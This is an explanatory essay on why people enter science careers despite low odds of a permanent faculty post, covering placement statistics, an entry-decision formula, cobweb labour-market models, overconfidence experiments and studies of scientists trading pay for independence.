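# Why aspiring scientists enter careers with poor odds

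## What the odds are and what could lead someone to accept them

Only a small share of people who earn a science PhD get a permanent research post at a university, and in many fields new PhDs have outnumbered the openings for decades. Economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for why students keep enrolling, and why many go on to further years of badly paid training. Newcomers may overrate their abilities or misread the job market. They may like research enough to accept poor terms, believe that the work does good, or expect a decent job outside the university if the plan fails. The same question has recently come up about newcomers to AI safety research, the study of how to reduce risks from artificial intelligence.

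### From PhD to permanent post

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from chemistry, where researchers can trace who ended up in which faculty post. A chemistry PhD typically takes six years, according to *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2021), a survey and field experiment with doctoral students at 54 American departments. The next step after the PhD is the postdoc, a temporary and comparatively low-paid research post in which a junior scientist accumulates publications and applies for grants. A postdoc is not formally required to become a chemistry professor, but research-intensive universities almost never hire a chemist straight from the PhD, and some people do two or three postdocs in a row.

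They hope for a tenure-track position, a faculty post that leads to permanent employment after a successful review. SRS's *Academic Employment of Recent Science and Engineering* (2001), a brief from the National Science Foundation's statisticians, put the normal length of the tenure process at four-year institutions at seven years. Someone who starts a PhD at 22 and spends six years on it, three as a postdoc and seven on the tenure track is 38 before the job is secure. Issues in Science and Technology's *Changing paths, changing demographics for academics* reported that moving directly from graduate school to the tenure track was once common, and that this changed in the 1990s.

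The postdoc years are expensive. Ganguli and colleagues collect several estimates of the cost. One is that postdocs earn 31% less per hour than the average American worker of any education level. Another is that a three-year postdoc cost around $60,000 in 2012, compared with three years in industry. The largest, from the economists Kahn and Ginther, is that people who do a postdoc in biomedicine give up about a fifth of their earnings potential over the first 15 years after the PhD, more than $200,000. Part of that loss comes after the postdoc, because former postdocs earn less when they start regular work than peers who left academia straight after the degree.

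### What a placement rate counts

A placement rate is the share of a programme's or field's graduates who reach a stated kind of job within a stated time. For chemistry, Ganguli and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of graduating students hold a tenure-track position at a research-intensive US university five years later. The worked example below assumes a rate of about 5%, which is consistent with that figure. For the life sciences, Sauermann and Roach (2016), who surveyed PhD students at 39 American universities, cite official figures of 14.3% (published in 2012) and 10.6% (published in 2016) for the share on the tenure track five years after graduation.

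These figures don't show whether biologists do better than chemists, because they count different jobs. The chemistry figure covers only research-intensive universities, so a chemist with a tenure-track job at a small teaching college doesn't count as a success, and neither does one who becomes a professor in Zurich. The life-science figure covers tenured and tenure-track posts at all kinds of academic institutions.

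The choice of denominator matters even more. Around a third of chemistry graduates do a postdoc. If almost nobody reaches a research-intensive faculty without one, then nearly all the successes come from that third, and a rate of 5% among all graduates becomes roughly 15% among those who did a postdoc. The lower rate is probably more relevant to a first-year student who doesn't yet know what she wants, and the higher one to a postdoc applying for faculty jobs. Sauermann and Roach make the same point about their own comparison. They note that many PhDs never aim for a faculty post, so those who do have better chances than the average for the field.

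The life-science figures come from the National Science Board's *Employed SEH doctorate recipients holding tenured and tenure-track appointments at academic institutions* (2018), which covers 1993 to 2015 (SEH stands for science, engineering and health). In this series, "five years after graduation" means three to five years after, and only people with jobs are counted. In 2015, 5.0% of employed life-science PhDs less than three years past the degree held a tenured or tenure-track post, compared with 8.1% of those three to five years past it. In the social sciences, the figures were 37.9% and 38.0%. The likely reason for the difference is the long postdoc in biology, which also means that a count at year five misses some biologists who will get a faculty job in year six or seven.

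The odds don't look terrible if they are defined loosely enough. In *Matching or Clashing*, a study of scientists in Germany, Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) summarise earlier research as finding that less than half of PhD scientists eventually get permanent posts in academic research. This figure sets no deadline and draws on other countries and fields, so it is compatible with a rate under 10% for American chemistry.

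### Where the rates stand now

The National Science Board series kept falling after the figures that Sauermann and Roach quote. The 14.3% is for 2008, and the 10.6% is for both 2010 and 2013. By 2015 the life-science share was 8.1%, less than half its 1993 level of 17.3%. Across all science, engineering and health fields, the share three to five years out fell from 27.0% in 1993 to 17.7% in 2015, though it fluctuated a good deal in between.

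Later figures take some assembly. The newest counts by tenure status describe 2023 and appear in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions*; the Center is the National Science Foundation's statistical agency. Among life-science PhDs less than ten years past the degree, 1,000 had tenure and 6,450 were on the tenure track. Those 7,450 people made up 27% of the life-science PhDs of that vintage who worked at four-year institutions. Most of the vintage worked somewhere else, though. A companion table, *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, has 78,500 of them employed across all sectors, and against that number the share is about 9.5%. (One table stops just short of ten years and the other includes the tenth, so the true share is slightly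 higher.)

The same division for all fields together gives about 13.6% in 2023, down from about 16.2% in 2019. The 2019 figure comes from dividing the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' count of PhDs within ten years of the degree who held tenured or tenure-track posts by the total in its *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation*. Between 2019 and 2023, the number holding such posts fell from 48,050 to 42,750, while the number employed in any job rose from 297,250 to 313,500. These figures don't exactly continue the three-to-five-year series, because a ten-year window mixes last year's graduates with people who have had a decade to find a post. But the life-science share is near a tenth by either count.

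The 2024 figures cover first jobs but not tenure. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* reports that 40% of new PhDs with a non-postdoc US job lined up were going into academia, down from 56% in 2004. That 40% includes every kind of university and college job, so the tenure-track share must be smaller. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of biological and biomedical graduates with a definite job or postdoc fell by 5 percentage points, to 63%. Among those with a definite position in the United States, the share taking a postdoc rose by 7 points. The total number of postdocs reached a record 69,877 in 2024, according to the center's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026). One would expect more postdocs and fewer firm offers if some graduates take a postdoc because they have no other option, but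 the counts alone can't establish that.

### A simple rule for entering

Suppose, then, that the chance of the desired job really is about one in twenty. Is it foolish to try? That depends on what else is at stake, and a small formula helps to keep track. A person enters if

pF + (1 − p)O + T > A

Here p is the person's own-chance belief, the probability they assign to getting the desired job. F is the value of a faculty career, and O is the value of whatever career follows if the attempt fails. T is the enjoyment of the training itself, and A is the value of the best alternative available today. All the values are on one scale that covers everything the person cares about, including pay, freedom, prestige and security.

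Suppose the ordinary alternative is worth 100 (A), a professorship is worth 200 (F), trying and failing to get one is worth 90 (O), and the training is neither pleasant nor unpleasant (T = 0). If the true p is 5%, entering is worth 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 90 = 95.5. That is less than 100, so a well-informed person stays out.

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same. The last column gives the value that number has to pass before entry becomes the better choice.

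| Change | Worth of entering | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | – |
| Believed p is 24% instead of 5% | 116.4 | 9.1% |
| T is 6 instead of 0 | 101.5 | 4.5 |
| F is 300 instead of 200 | 100.5 | 290 |
| O is 96 instead of 90 | 101.2 | 94.7 |

All four changes reverse the decision, but only the change in p involves a false belief. That belief, that p is 24%, was the average among doctoral students surveyed in 2017. A person who values the pleasure of lab work at six points, or a professor's independence at 300, is making no error. Economists have tested since 2004 whether scientists accept lower pay for independence. Mission motivation, the willingness to accept worse pay or odds because one believes the work benefits others, fits into the same formula. It raises F if the benefit comes from holding the post, and T if the research done in training already helps someone.

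So entering at poor odds does not by itself reveal a mistake. An observer who knows only that someone entered and that the odds were 5% cannot tell which of the four people in the table that person is. This is even harder when several small differences combine. Someone who believes p is 7%, gets one point of enjoyment from training and has a fallback worth 92 will enter, because entering is worth 100.6 to them, although none of those changes alone would have been enough.

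At odds of 5%, a small rise in the value of the fallback can justify entry as well as a much larger rise in the value of the prize, though people who write about long-shot careers tend to dwell on the prize. The prize carries a weight of 0.05 and the fallback a weight of 0.95. For entry to make sense, F (the prize) would have to rise by 45% or O (the fallback) by about 5%.

Evidence on whether the fallback is good is mixed. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the chemical and pharmaceutical industries and the government are major employers of chemistry PhDs, and that many such employers value postdoctoral training. Kahn and Ginther's earnings figures suggest that the fallback is poor, at least financially and at least in biomedicine. The value of the alternative, A, also varies between people. American universities face looser limits on work visas than private firms do, so a foreign graduate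 may find the outside job hard to get or keep. If that lowers A from 100 to 95, entry at 95.5 is worth it, even if nothing else changes and the graduate judges p correctly.

The rule treats a gamble as worth its average payoff, but a person who dislikes risk would want rather more than 100 before giving up a safe job. It also treats a series of decisions as one: whether to start the PhD, finish it, take a postdoc, and take another. At each point, the years already spent can't be recovered, so only the remaining sacrifices and chances count. A student in year five can therefore be right to continue a course that he would have been right to refuse in year one. The freedom to quit after a year or two, before making most of the sacrifices, also makes starting somewhat more attractive than the rule suggests.

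### Being wrong about the market and being wrong about oneself

If people enter because p is too high, we still need to explain how it became too high. Ganguli and colleagues asked students to estimate the share of fellow students in their programme who would reach a tenure-track job at a research-intensive university (the peer belief) and their own chance of reaching one (the own-chance belief). The peer belief reflects what a student thinks of the market, while the own-chance belief also reflects ability and how much the student wants the job.

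Market over-optimism is the belief that one's peers are more likely to be placed than they actually are. For example, a student in a programme with a 5% placement rate might think that 20% of her classmates will become professors and give herself a 24% chance. She considers herself slightly above average, which may well be true. Nearly all of her error comes from overestimating her classmates' chances, and seeing the programme's placement record can correct it. If her opinion of herself relative to her classmates stays the same, her own estimate should drop to about 6%, which is low enough to keep her out in the example above. Sharing this record takes little effort, but when Ganguli and colleagues checked the websites of 56 chemistry departments before their study, they found no placement information for 70% of them. Princeton's department was an exception, listing its graduates and where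 they went.

Overconfidence means believing that one's chance of getting a job is higher than one's record and the placement rate support. For example, a student with an ordinary publication record may know that the placement rate is 5% and still put his own chance at 24%. The programme's statistics would not change his estimate, because he already knows them. He would need to learn how he compares with the people who got the jobs, perhaps from a frank adviser or from the publication lists of recent hires. If his record were outstanding, 24% might be about right.

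This makes it hard to show that any individual is overconfident. It is easier to show for a group, because students' estimates of their own chances should average out to their programme's placement rate. If the average estimate is 24% and the rate is 5%, many of the students must be too optimistic, even if nobody can say which ones. This check works only if the whole programme answers, including students who don't want to become professors and put their chances near zero. If mostly keen students answer, the average will be higher, and some of the excess will be justified.

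Some errors, even large ones, don't change what anyone does. If the student with T = 6 believes her chance is 24%, entering seems to her to be worth 122.4. If she learns her true chance, that figure falls to 101.5, but she still enters.

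## Before 2004: Overvalued prizes and outdated wage signals

### Smith's lottery of the law

The idea that newcomers to a profession overrate their chances is older than the modern PhD. Adam Smith put it forward in 1776 in *The Wealth of Nations*, in a chapter on why some jobs pay more than others (Book I, chapter 10). He listed five things that can make up for low pay or offset high pay, including how pleasant the work is, how much it costs to learn, and the beginner's chance of success.

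Smith thought that a boy apprenticed to a shoemaker would almost certainly learn to make shoes, but that if he studied law, the odds were at least twenty to one against his ever making a living by it. That is close to the placement rate of about 5% assumed earlier for American chemists. The timing is also similar, since Smith's successful barrister starts to make money at nearly forty.

Smith then asked what the winner would have to earn for the gamble to be fair. Suppose 21 young men each give up £500 in fees and lost wages, and one of them succeeds. For the group to break even, his practice has to bring in £10,500 more than an ordinary income. Smith believed that lawyers' fees, however extravagant they looked, never came near this. He suggested comparing what all the shoemakers in a town earn and spend in a year with what all the barristers and law students at the inns of court earn and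 spend. The shoemakers would earn more than they spent, and the lawyers and students far less. But he printed no accounts, so both the odds and the shortfall are guesses based on observation.

Smith gave two reasons why people crowd into the law, and each affects a different part of the entry rule. The first is the desire for reputation. Public admiration is part of what a successful professional earns, a considerable part in medicine, more in law, and "almost the whole" in poetry and philosophy. Someone who values admiration highly puts a high value on the prize (F). The second is confidence, which raises the believed chance of success (p). Smith separated people's conceit about their abilities from their "absurd presumption in their own good fortune", which he thought even more common.

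Smith's main evidence for this presumption is the success of state lotteries, and it is weaker than it looks. He himself says that sober people buy tickets even though they know the price is perhaps 20 or 30% more than the chance is worth. He adds that there would be less demand for a lottery with no prize above £20, even if it were much closer to fair. If buyers simply misjudged odds, they should misjudge them in the small lottery too. Their behavior sounds more like a taste for a small chance of a very large prize.

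Fire insurance is better evidence, because it has no grand prize to tempt people. Smith thought premiums were moderate, yet he estimated that at least nineteen houses in twenty, and perhaps ninety-nine in a hundred, were uninsured.

He also thought that people most disregard risk at the age when they choose a profession. His example is the young volunteer who enlists at the start of a war, for less than a labourer's pay and with almost no prospect of promotion, because he imagines a thousand chances to win honour.

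Elsewhere in the chapter, Smith gives a third explanation that depends on neither fame nor error. He wrote that people like hunting and fishing so much that more of them take it up than can live comfortably by it, which keeps their earnings low. Economists began to test the same argument on scientists' pay in 2004.

### Students who follow today's salaries

The mistake Smith attributed to young men always draws too many of them into a career. In the 1970s the Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman proposed a different mistake, which doesn't require vanity and produces too few entrants about as often as too many.

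People argued for years about whether the United States was short of engineers. Kuehn and Salzman recount that economists who looked at wages and employment in the 1950s and 1960s found little sign of a classic shortage. Later work treated engineering as a special labor market. Training is long and tightly prescribed, so supply responds late. Salaries can rise sharply in the meantime because firms can't easily replace engineers with other workers.

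The cycle that follows has four steps:

1. Demand for engineers rises, and salaries rise with it because no new engineers are available yet.
2. School leavers see the high salaries and enrol in large numbers.
3. They all graduate years later, employers have more applicants than jobs, and starting salaries fall.
4. The next school leavers see the low salaries and stay away, which creates the next shortage.

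Economists call this a cobweb model because prices and quantities trace a cobweb shape on a supply-and-demand diagram, as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*

An invented example shows how the swings arise. Suppose 1,000 engineers graduate in each cohort and start on a salary of 100. Demand then jumps enough to raise the starting salary for 1,000 graduates to 118. Every ten extra graduates lower the salary by one point, and every point above 100 draws eight more students into a four-year course. For simplicity, a new cohort starts only when the last one graduates.

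| Year | New graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 118.0 |
| 4 | 1,144 | 103.6 |
| 8 | 1,029 | 115.1 |
| 12 | 1,121 | 105.9 |
| 16 | 1,047 | 113.3 |

The market moves toward 1,080 graduates at a salary of 110 but overshoots every time. Each gap between the salary and 110 is 0.8 times as large as the previous one, with the opposite sign. The 0.8 is students' response to salaries (8 per point) multiplied by salaries' response to graduates (0.1 point each). If the product were above 1, the swings would grow.

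Students who enrolled when the salary was 118 graduate into a salary of 103.6. They knew the current salary and may have judged their own talents perfectly, but they didn't account for other students responding to the same salary. Those who enrolled when the salary was low, and fewer others did, start on 115.1.

Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied the cobweb model to the American engineering market between 1948 and 1972. Freeman had already studied physicists in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975). Syverson's 1988 thesis repeated the engineering analysis, extended it to 1986, and found that the model still tracked enrolments accurately. Both research spending and engineers' starting salaries relative to the median income of college graduates mattered.

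That is good evidence that students respond to pay, but weaker evidence that they are short-sighted. If high salaries today usually mean that demand will last, forward-looking students will also enrol when salaries are high. Distinguishing short-sighted students from forward-looking ones requires comparing different assumptions about what students expect.

According to a National Academies account, Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, compared models in which students respond to past wages, current wages alone (the cobweb case), estimated future wages, or a mixture of past and future wages. They concluded that students look ahead. Enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, and a model in which students make some use of forecasts fitted the data reasonably well.

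In the invented market above, students with foresight would work out that 110 is the salary that can last. After the jump in demand, 1,080 of them would enrol, and four years later the salary would settle at 110. The swings would shrink even if real students had less foresight than this. But Ryoo and Rosen inferred students' expectations from enrolments, and a model can fit total enrolment well even if many students are badly wrong in ways that cancel out.

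It is also unclear how much of this applies to the PhD. The economists who discussed the Ryoo–Rosen model praised it for making expectations explicit, but warned that lags are much longer in doctoral markets. An undergraduate engineer has to look four years ahead, while a chemist who plans on a PhD and a postdoc has to look about nine years ahead and guess at the number of vacancies more than the salary. Immigration, by contrast, shortens the lag. According to an appendix on the cobweb model in another National Academies report, employers have been able since 1990 to bring in engineers on temporary visas within a year, which makes the cycles faster and the wage swings smaller.

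The cobweb has a more basic problem as an explanation of academic careers. Gluts should alternate with shortages, but the glut of science PhDs has lasted for decades. Outdated information can still produce a lasting error if the market keeps getting worse. For example, the tenure-track share among recent life-science PhDs fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1993 and 2015. A student who always relied on nine-year-old information would have overestimated that share by almost four points on average. This error always runs in the same direction, but it is far too small to make a student with a 5% chance believe the chance is 24%.

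### A market-entry game

Psychologists had already found that most people rate themselves above average at driving and at almost anything else desirable. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) tested whether such beliefs lead people to enter competitions they should avoid. Camerer and Lovallo used a laboratory market that everyone understood, which made it easier to tell whether people overrated themselves.

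About a dozen players decide, without talking, whether to enter a market. The experimenters announce its capacity, the number of entrants who can make money. Players who stay out neither gain nor lose. The top-ranked entrants, up to the capacity, share $50, with higher ranks getting more, and every other entrant loses $10. With a capacity of four, the winners get $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine people enter, the five losers lose $50 between them, so the group breaks even. With seven entrants the group makes $20, and with eleven it loses $20.

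Entrants are ranked at random in half of the rounds and by their skill at puzzles or trivia questions in the other half. Players answer these questions only after making all their entry decisions. A player who enjoys gambling should enter equally often in both kinds of round, so the difference in how often players enter isolates the effect of their beliefs about their own skill.

More people entered when rank depended on skill than when it depended on chance. The difference was larger in sessions where Camerer and Lovallo had told potential volunteers beforehand that skill at trivia would affect their earnings. In those sessions, entrants lost money on average when skill decided the ranking but made money when chance did.

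Camerer and Lovallo's explanation is reference-group neglect, which Collins, in *Overconfidence*, sums up as forgetting that the other players also volunteered because they thought they were good. For example, someone who knows more about sport than nine in ten of his friends signs up for a sports quiz and finds that the other contestants also know more than nine in ten of theirs.

This seems a natural description of a doctoral programme. If the best ten students in a university class of 200 go on to a PhD, each has spent years in the top 5% and has learned to think of herself that way. But that rank tells her almost nothing about whether she will get a faculty post, because her fellow doctoral students all have the same history.

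The players also forecast how many people would enter, and poor forecasts did not explain the losses. Many entered while expecting the average entrant to lose money. They knew the number of places and had a fair idea of the number of competitors, which is roughly what a student learns from a placement rate. If doctoral students are like these players, publishing placement rates will help less than one might hope.

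Moore and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2007 but varied how hard the task was. Collins reports that too many people entered when competing looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. An academic career looks hard to most people, so on this evidence one might expect too few applicants. Most future PhD students may have found their coursework easy and expect the same of research, but this is a guess.

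Other economists have argued that overconfidence plays no part in the extra entry. People may like uncertain bets on things they feel competent at, and would enter a contest of skill even if they estimated their chances correctly. A doctoral student with this taste would enjoy testing herself, which would increase her enjoyment of training (T) without changing p.

Another worry is that a six-year PhD has much higher stakes than a $10 loss, though it is hard to say whether higher stakes make the error more or less likely. People may think harder when more is at stake, and a doctoral student gets years of feedback from failed experiments and referees before she has to decide about a postdoc. But a student who has told her family she is going to be a professor may find it harder to judge that feedback objectively than a player who has lost $10. A student who doesn't become a professor also still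 has a fallback career. I would treat the experiment as proof that the error exists under controlled conditions, but it gives almost no information about how common the error is among PhD students.

### Asking the students

For *At Cross Purposes*, Golde and Dore (2001) surveyed doctoral students in 1999 who were in at least their third year. The students came from 11 arts and sciences fields and mostly from 27 American universities. The survey received 4,114 replies, a response rate of 42.3%.

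When asked whether they were interested in a faculty job at any point in the future, 63.0% of respondents said yes and another 24.1% said maybe. In answer to a separate question, 48.2% said that becoming a professor was "definitely" realistic, and 43.1% said "possibly". Golde and Dore contrasted these hopes with evidence that no more than half of PhDs in such fields end up on the tenure track. They wrote of "naive optimism" among entering students, many of whom were later bitter that they had not known about the job market.

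Fields differ widely, which the totals do not show. The table's last column gives the share of earlier graduates who held tenure-track posts five years after the PhD (ten years for English).

| Field | Definitely interested now | Definitely realistic | On the tenure track |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 42.7% | 58% |
| Sociology | 55.7% | 62.2% | 51% |
| Mathematics | 57.1% | 59.2% | 41% |
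| Geology | 37.9% | 38.6% | 30% |
| Chemistry | 19.8% | 40.4% | 17% |
| Psychology | 37.4% | 54.5% | 16% |

Psychology best fits the explanation that students are naively optimistic. More than half of psychology students called a faculty career definitely realistic, but about one in six graduates had a tenure-track post after five years. English doesn't fit this explanation at all, because the share of students who were sure the career was realistic was smaller than the share of earlier graduates who had achieved it.

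In chemistry, whether students were too optimistic depends on which survey answer is compared with job outcomes. Twice as many students called the career definitely realistic as were definitely interested in it, and the share who were definitely interested is close to the 17% who got such posts. If most of that 17% really wanted the job, then the students who wanted it had excellent odds and calling it realistic was fair, but not if many of them failed while less interested classmates took teaching posts. We can't tell from the survey which happened, because Golde and Dore did not follow the same students into their jobs.

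"Realistic" also doesn't translate into a probability. A student might call a career realistic because she expects to get the job, or because she thinks she could do it well if someone hired her. She could reasonably answer "possibly realistic" with either a 5% or a 50% chance of getting the job.

The answers about interest have the opposite problem, since they already partly reflect students' expectations about the job market. Among the 2,505 students who wanted a faculty career, 42.5% said that the academic job market had made them less interested. Others had presumably lost interest entirely and so weren't in that group. A chemist who says she isn't interested in being a professor may prefer industry, or may have given up on getting a faculty job.

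Of those 2,505 students, 69.9% said that salary levels, which drive entry in the cobweb model, had no effect on their interest in the career, while 83.2% said that enjoyment of teaching drew them to it and 72.1% said the same of research. These answers fit the idea that people accept poor terms for work they like. But the group did not include students whom the pay had already driven away, so the answers are weak evidence of how salaries affect entry.

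Golde and Dore's question about where students expected to work came closest to a forecast. Of those interested in faculty careers, 54.1% had a very strong preference for a large research university, but only 19.6% of students thought it very likely that they would work at one. Only 3.9% preferred community colleges, but 16.6% thought they were likely to end up at one. So students could distinguish what they wanted from what they expected when asked to, and many expected to settle for less than they wanted.

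The National Doctoral Program Survey, from about the same time, had 32,000 participants. According to a summary by CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, the common perception was that most doctoral students wanted an academic job when they started and thought they would be able to get one. Having nearly eight times as many respondents makes the averages more precise, but "able to get one" still isn't a number that can be compared with a placement rate. Researchers who surveyed PhD students from 2010 onwards first asked about preferences alone, in a question that began "Putting job availability aside" and was reprinted by Inside Higher Ed.

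## 2004 to 2014: Whether scientists accept lower pay for independence

Adam Smith's hunters and anglers accept poor earnings because they enjoy what they do. Many of the doctoral students in Golde and Dore's survey described themselves in much the same way, but they gave up nothing by saying so. Turning down money is stronger evidence, and in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern looked for scientists who had done so.

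In economics, a compensating differential is the extra pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job, or the pay workers give up for an attractive one. If scientists value independence, a job with more of it should pay less than an otherwise identical job.

### Several offers to the same biologist

The problem is that more able researchers tend to get job offers with both higher pay and more freedom. In an invented example, Ana and Ben are biologists, and Ana is the more able. Firms are either open, meaning they let their scientists publish, or closed.

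| | Offers from closed firms | Offers from open firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $90,000 | $75,000, $75,000, $75,000 |
| Ben | $60,000, $60,000, $60,000 | $50,000 |

Ana and Ben would each lose a sixth of their pay by choosing an open firm. Anyone who pooled the eight salaries would instead conclude that scientists give up nothing for the right to publish, because the open firms' offers average $68,750 and the closed firms' offers average $67,500.

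Stern compared each offer only with other offers to the same person. He gave every biologist a separate baseline (a "fixed effect") and measured how far each salary offer was above or below it. Talent, reputation and a famous supervisor raise all of a person's offers, so they don't affect the comparison even if the economist can't measure them.

Open jobs might also pay more because scientists who take part in open science are more productive, and firms share the gain with them. Heidi Williams sets out Stern's model in *Scientific workforce* (2015), her lecture notes for a course at MIT. A scientist's wage is

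w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)SCI

Here γ is ability, β₀ is what a unit of ability is worth to a closed firm, and SCI is 1 at a science-oriented firm and 0 elsewhere. Per unit of ability, βₛ is the extra output from a science orientation and αₛ is the scientist's taste for science. φ is the fraction of the extra output that the scientist bargains for. The science-oriented job pays less only if αₛ is larger than φβₛ. The pay gap can be smaller than the value the scientist places on science, because she also receives part of the extra output. If a biologist values open science at $20,000 a year and bargains for $5,000 of the extra output, her pay falls by only $15,000.

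Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoc at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. His main sample has 66 people with 164 final-round offers. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoc projects.

When Stern pooled the offers, science-oriented jobs paid slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared offers made to the same person, science-oriented jobs paid significantly less. After further controls, the estimate was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which means an open offer paid about 17% less than a closed one. Williams describes this as a 20% discount. Universities' low salaries don't explain the gap, since the result was similar when Stern kept only the non-academic offers.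 He also looked at the freedom to choose projects, which is closer to independence than the right to publish is. When he ranked each person's offers by pay, jobs with this freedom tended to rank lower, as did jobs with strong colleagues.

The 20% figure is uncertain. Statistical significance only rules out a discount of zero, and if the estimate of −0.19 barely passed the usual 5% test, it would be compatible with anything from almost no discount to about 32%. Biologists whose offers all allowed publishing also add nothing to the estimate of the discount, so the effective sample is probably smaller than 66.

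Comparing offers made to the same person removes differences between people but not between jobs. If open firms are in nicer cities, scientists accept part of the lower pay in exchange for the location. Stern did check whether some offers were less serious than others, and found that accepted and rejected offers looked comparable. Biologists with several offers also had offers much like those of biologists with only one, which makes it more plausible that the result applies to both groups.

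Scientists who do accept lower pay may not do so out of love for science. Williams points out that they might do it to build a publication list that helps them get a better job later. A biologist who gives up $10,000 a year for that reason is investing in a career, much like someone who pays for a business degree.

### Which students prefer academia

Stern's biologists had all chosen to do a postdoc, so they may have liked academic research more than most PhDs. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 science and engineering students still working on their PhDs. They divided the taste for science into a desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, and an interest in basic research. They also measured how much students cared about salary, access to resources, and "downstream" work, which is closer to a finished product. They then examined how well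 these preferences predicted whether a student would rather do research in a university or a company.

Students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science, cared more about salary and resources, and were more interested in downstream work. *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011) reports that the student survey covered three universities and reduces the contrast to two preferences: students who cared more about money leaned towards industry, and those who cared more about independence leaned towards academia.

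Someone who cares about resources may also be interested in research. The students associated industrial research with better access to cutting-edge equipment, so a chemist who wants the best instruments might choose a drug company for scientific reasons.

These are differences between averages, and many people don't fit them. In a later study of working scientists, *Twins or Strangers?*, Sauermann and Stephan (2010) found that 81% of academic researchers and 61% of industrial ones rated independence "very important" in a job. In a group with equal numbers from each sector, guessing "university" for everyone who gave that answer and "company" for everyone else would be right 60% of the time, only a little better than tossing a coin.

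### The price of giving up publishing

A rating of "very important" doesn't show how much money a person would give up for something. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) estimated that amount for one part of the taste for science, using answers from over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs.

*The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the paper with 1,400 life scientists, describes the method. The researchers asked each scientist for their reservation wage, the lowest salary they would accept, for several industrial research positions that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. A scientist who would take the job for $80,000 with publishing and $95,000 without it values publishing at $15,000. Because the positions were otherwise identical, nicer cities can't distort the answer as they might in Stern's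 data.

Almost no amount of extra pay would persuade some candidates to give up publishing. But over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up without being paid more. A few scientists even seemed to regard publishing as a burden. In the 2011 working paper, also called *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach concluded that some firms that want their researchers to publish may have to pay them extra.

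Such large differences change the meaning of Stern's average. Suppose that out of 100 scientists, 40 would give up publishing for nothing, 40 for $10,000 and 20 for $40,000, which averages $12,000. If there are only 30 closed jobs, firms can fill them with people who don't mind and pay no premium. With 60 closed jobs, firms have to pay $10,000, and with 90 they have to pay $40,000. Scientists' tastes are the same in all three cases, but the market premium depends on which scientists firms have to persuade, so it may be far from the typical scientist's price.

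Stern's 20% is hard to apply to PhD students in general, because his biologists had trained at leading institutions, and Sauermann and Roach found that people from top-tier institutions asked for more pay to give up publishing. A random group of PhD students would probably accept a smaller discount.

The price was also higher among candidates who wanted peer recognition or wanted to contribute to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. Candidates who believed they had high ability also asked for more, which supports Stern's assumption that more able scientists value open science more. But they aren't cheap to hire for firms that allow publishing, because they expected higher salaries whether or not they could publish.

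The result about believed ability also makes it harder to separate a taste for science from overconfidence. A student who overrates her talent may expect her papers to bring more recognition than they will, and so want much higher pay to give up writing them. She would also think her chance of a faculty post was higher than it is. An economist who saw only how much pay she wanted would attribute all of it to a strong taste for science, when part of it came from overrating her talent.

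### How much freer academic jobs are

Wanting independence is a reason to choose an academic career only if academic jobs offer more of it. Sauermann and Stephan used a National Science Foundation survey from 2003 to compare 3,187 academic and 1,831 industrial researchers, all with PhDs in the life or physical sciences. The survey had no direct measure of freedom, so they used how satisfied researchers were with their independence.

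| | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with independence | 78% | 51% |
| Mainly doing basic research | 70% | 6% |
| Published at least once in five years | 92% | 62% |

Academics were clearly more satisfied with their independence than industrial scientists were, but about half of the industrial scientists were also very satisfied with theirs. Preferences could affect this comparison, since a researcher who never wanted much freedom is easily content with what a company allows, but the gap persisted when Sauermann and Stephan controlled for how much each person valued independence.

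For a student weighing an uncertain academic career, these figures imply a higher value for both the fallback (O in the entry rule) and the prize (F). If she doesn't become a professor, she still has a fair chance of a job where she can publish and is happy with her freedom. People with a strong taste for science also go into industry. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* found that PhDs in industrial research who were motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more novel and influential patents.

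Academics also differ in how much freedom they have. Researchers off the tenure track made up 26% of the academic sample and reported much less independence than their tenure-track colleagues. Many of them probably worked on other scientists' projects. Sauermann and Stephan left out postdocs, many of whom also work in someone else's laboratory on that person's grant.

Industrial scientists earned about $25,000 a year more than academic scientists, but within the sample, the correlation between independence and pay was either absent or slightly positive. Sauermann and Stephan suggest that tenure-track professors and managers tend to have more of both, while other scientists have little of either. As in the example of Ana and Ben, such differences between people can hide a trade-off between pay and independence, and a survey that records only one job per person can't rule this out.

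Balsmeier and Pellens (2014), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, tried to compare the pay of similar scientists in academia and industry. Their Belgian sample had 486 academic and 759 industrial scientists. The pay gap between the sectors was 28%, but it fell to 13% after they adjusted for the scientists' characteristics and for who chooses each sector. They could match people only on traits the survey recorded, however, and an academic with unusual talent might give up much more than 13%.

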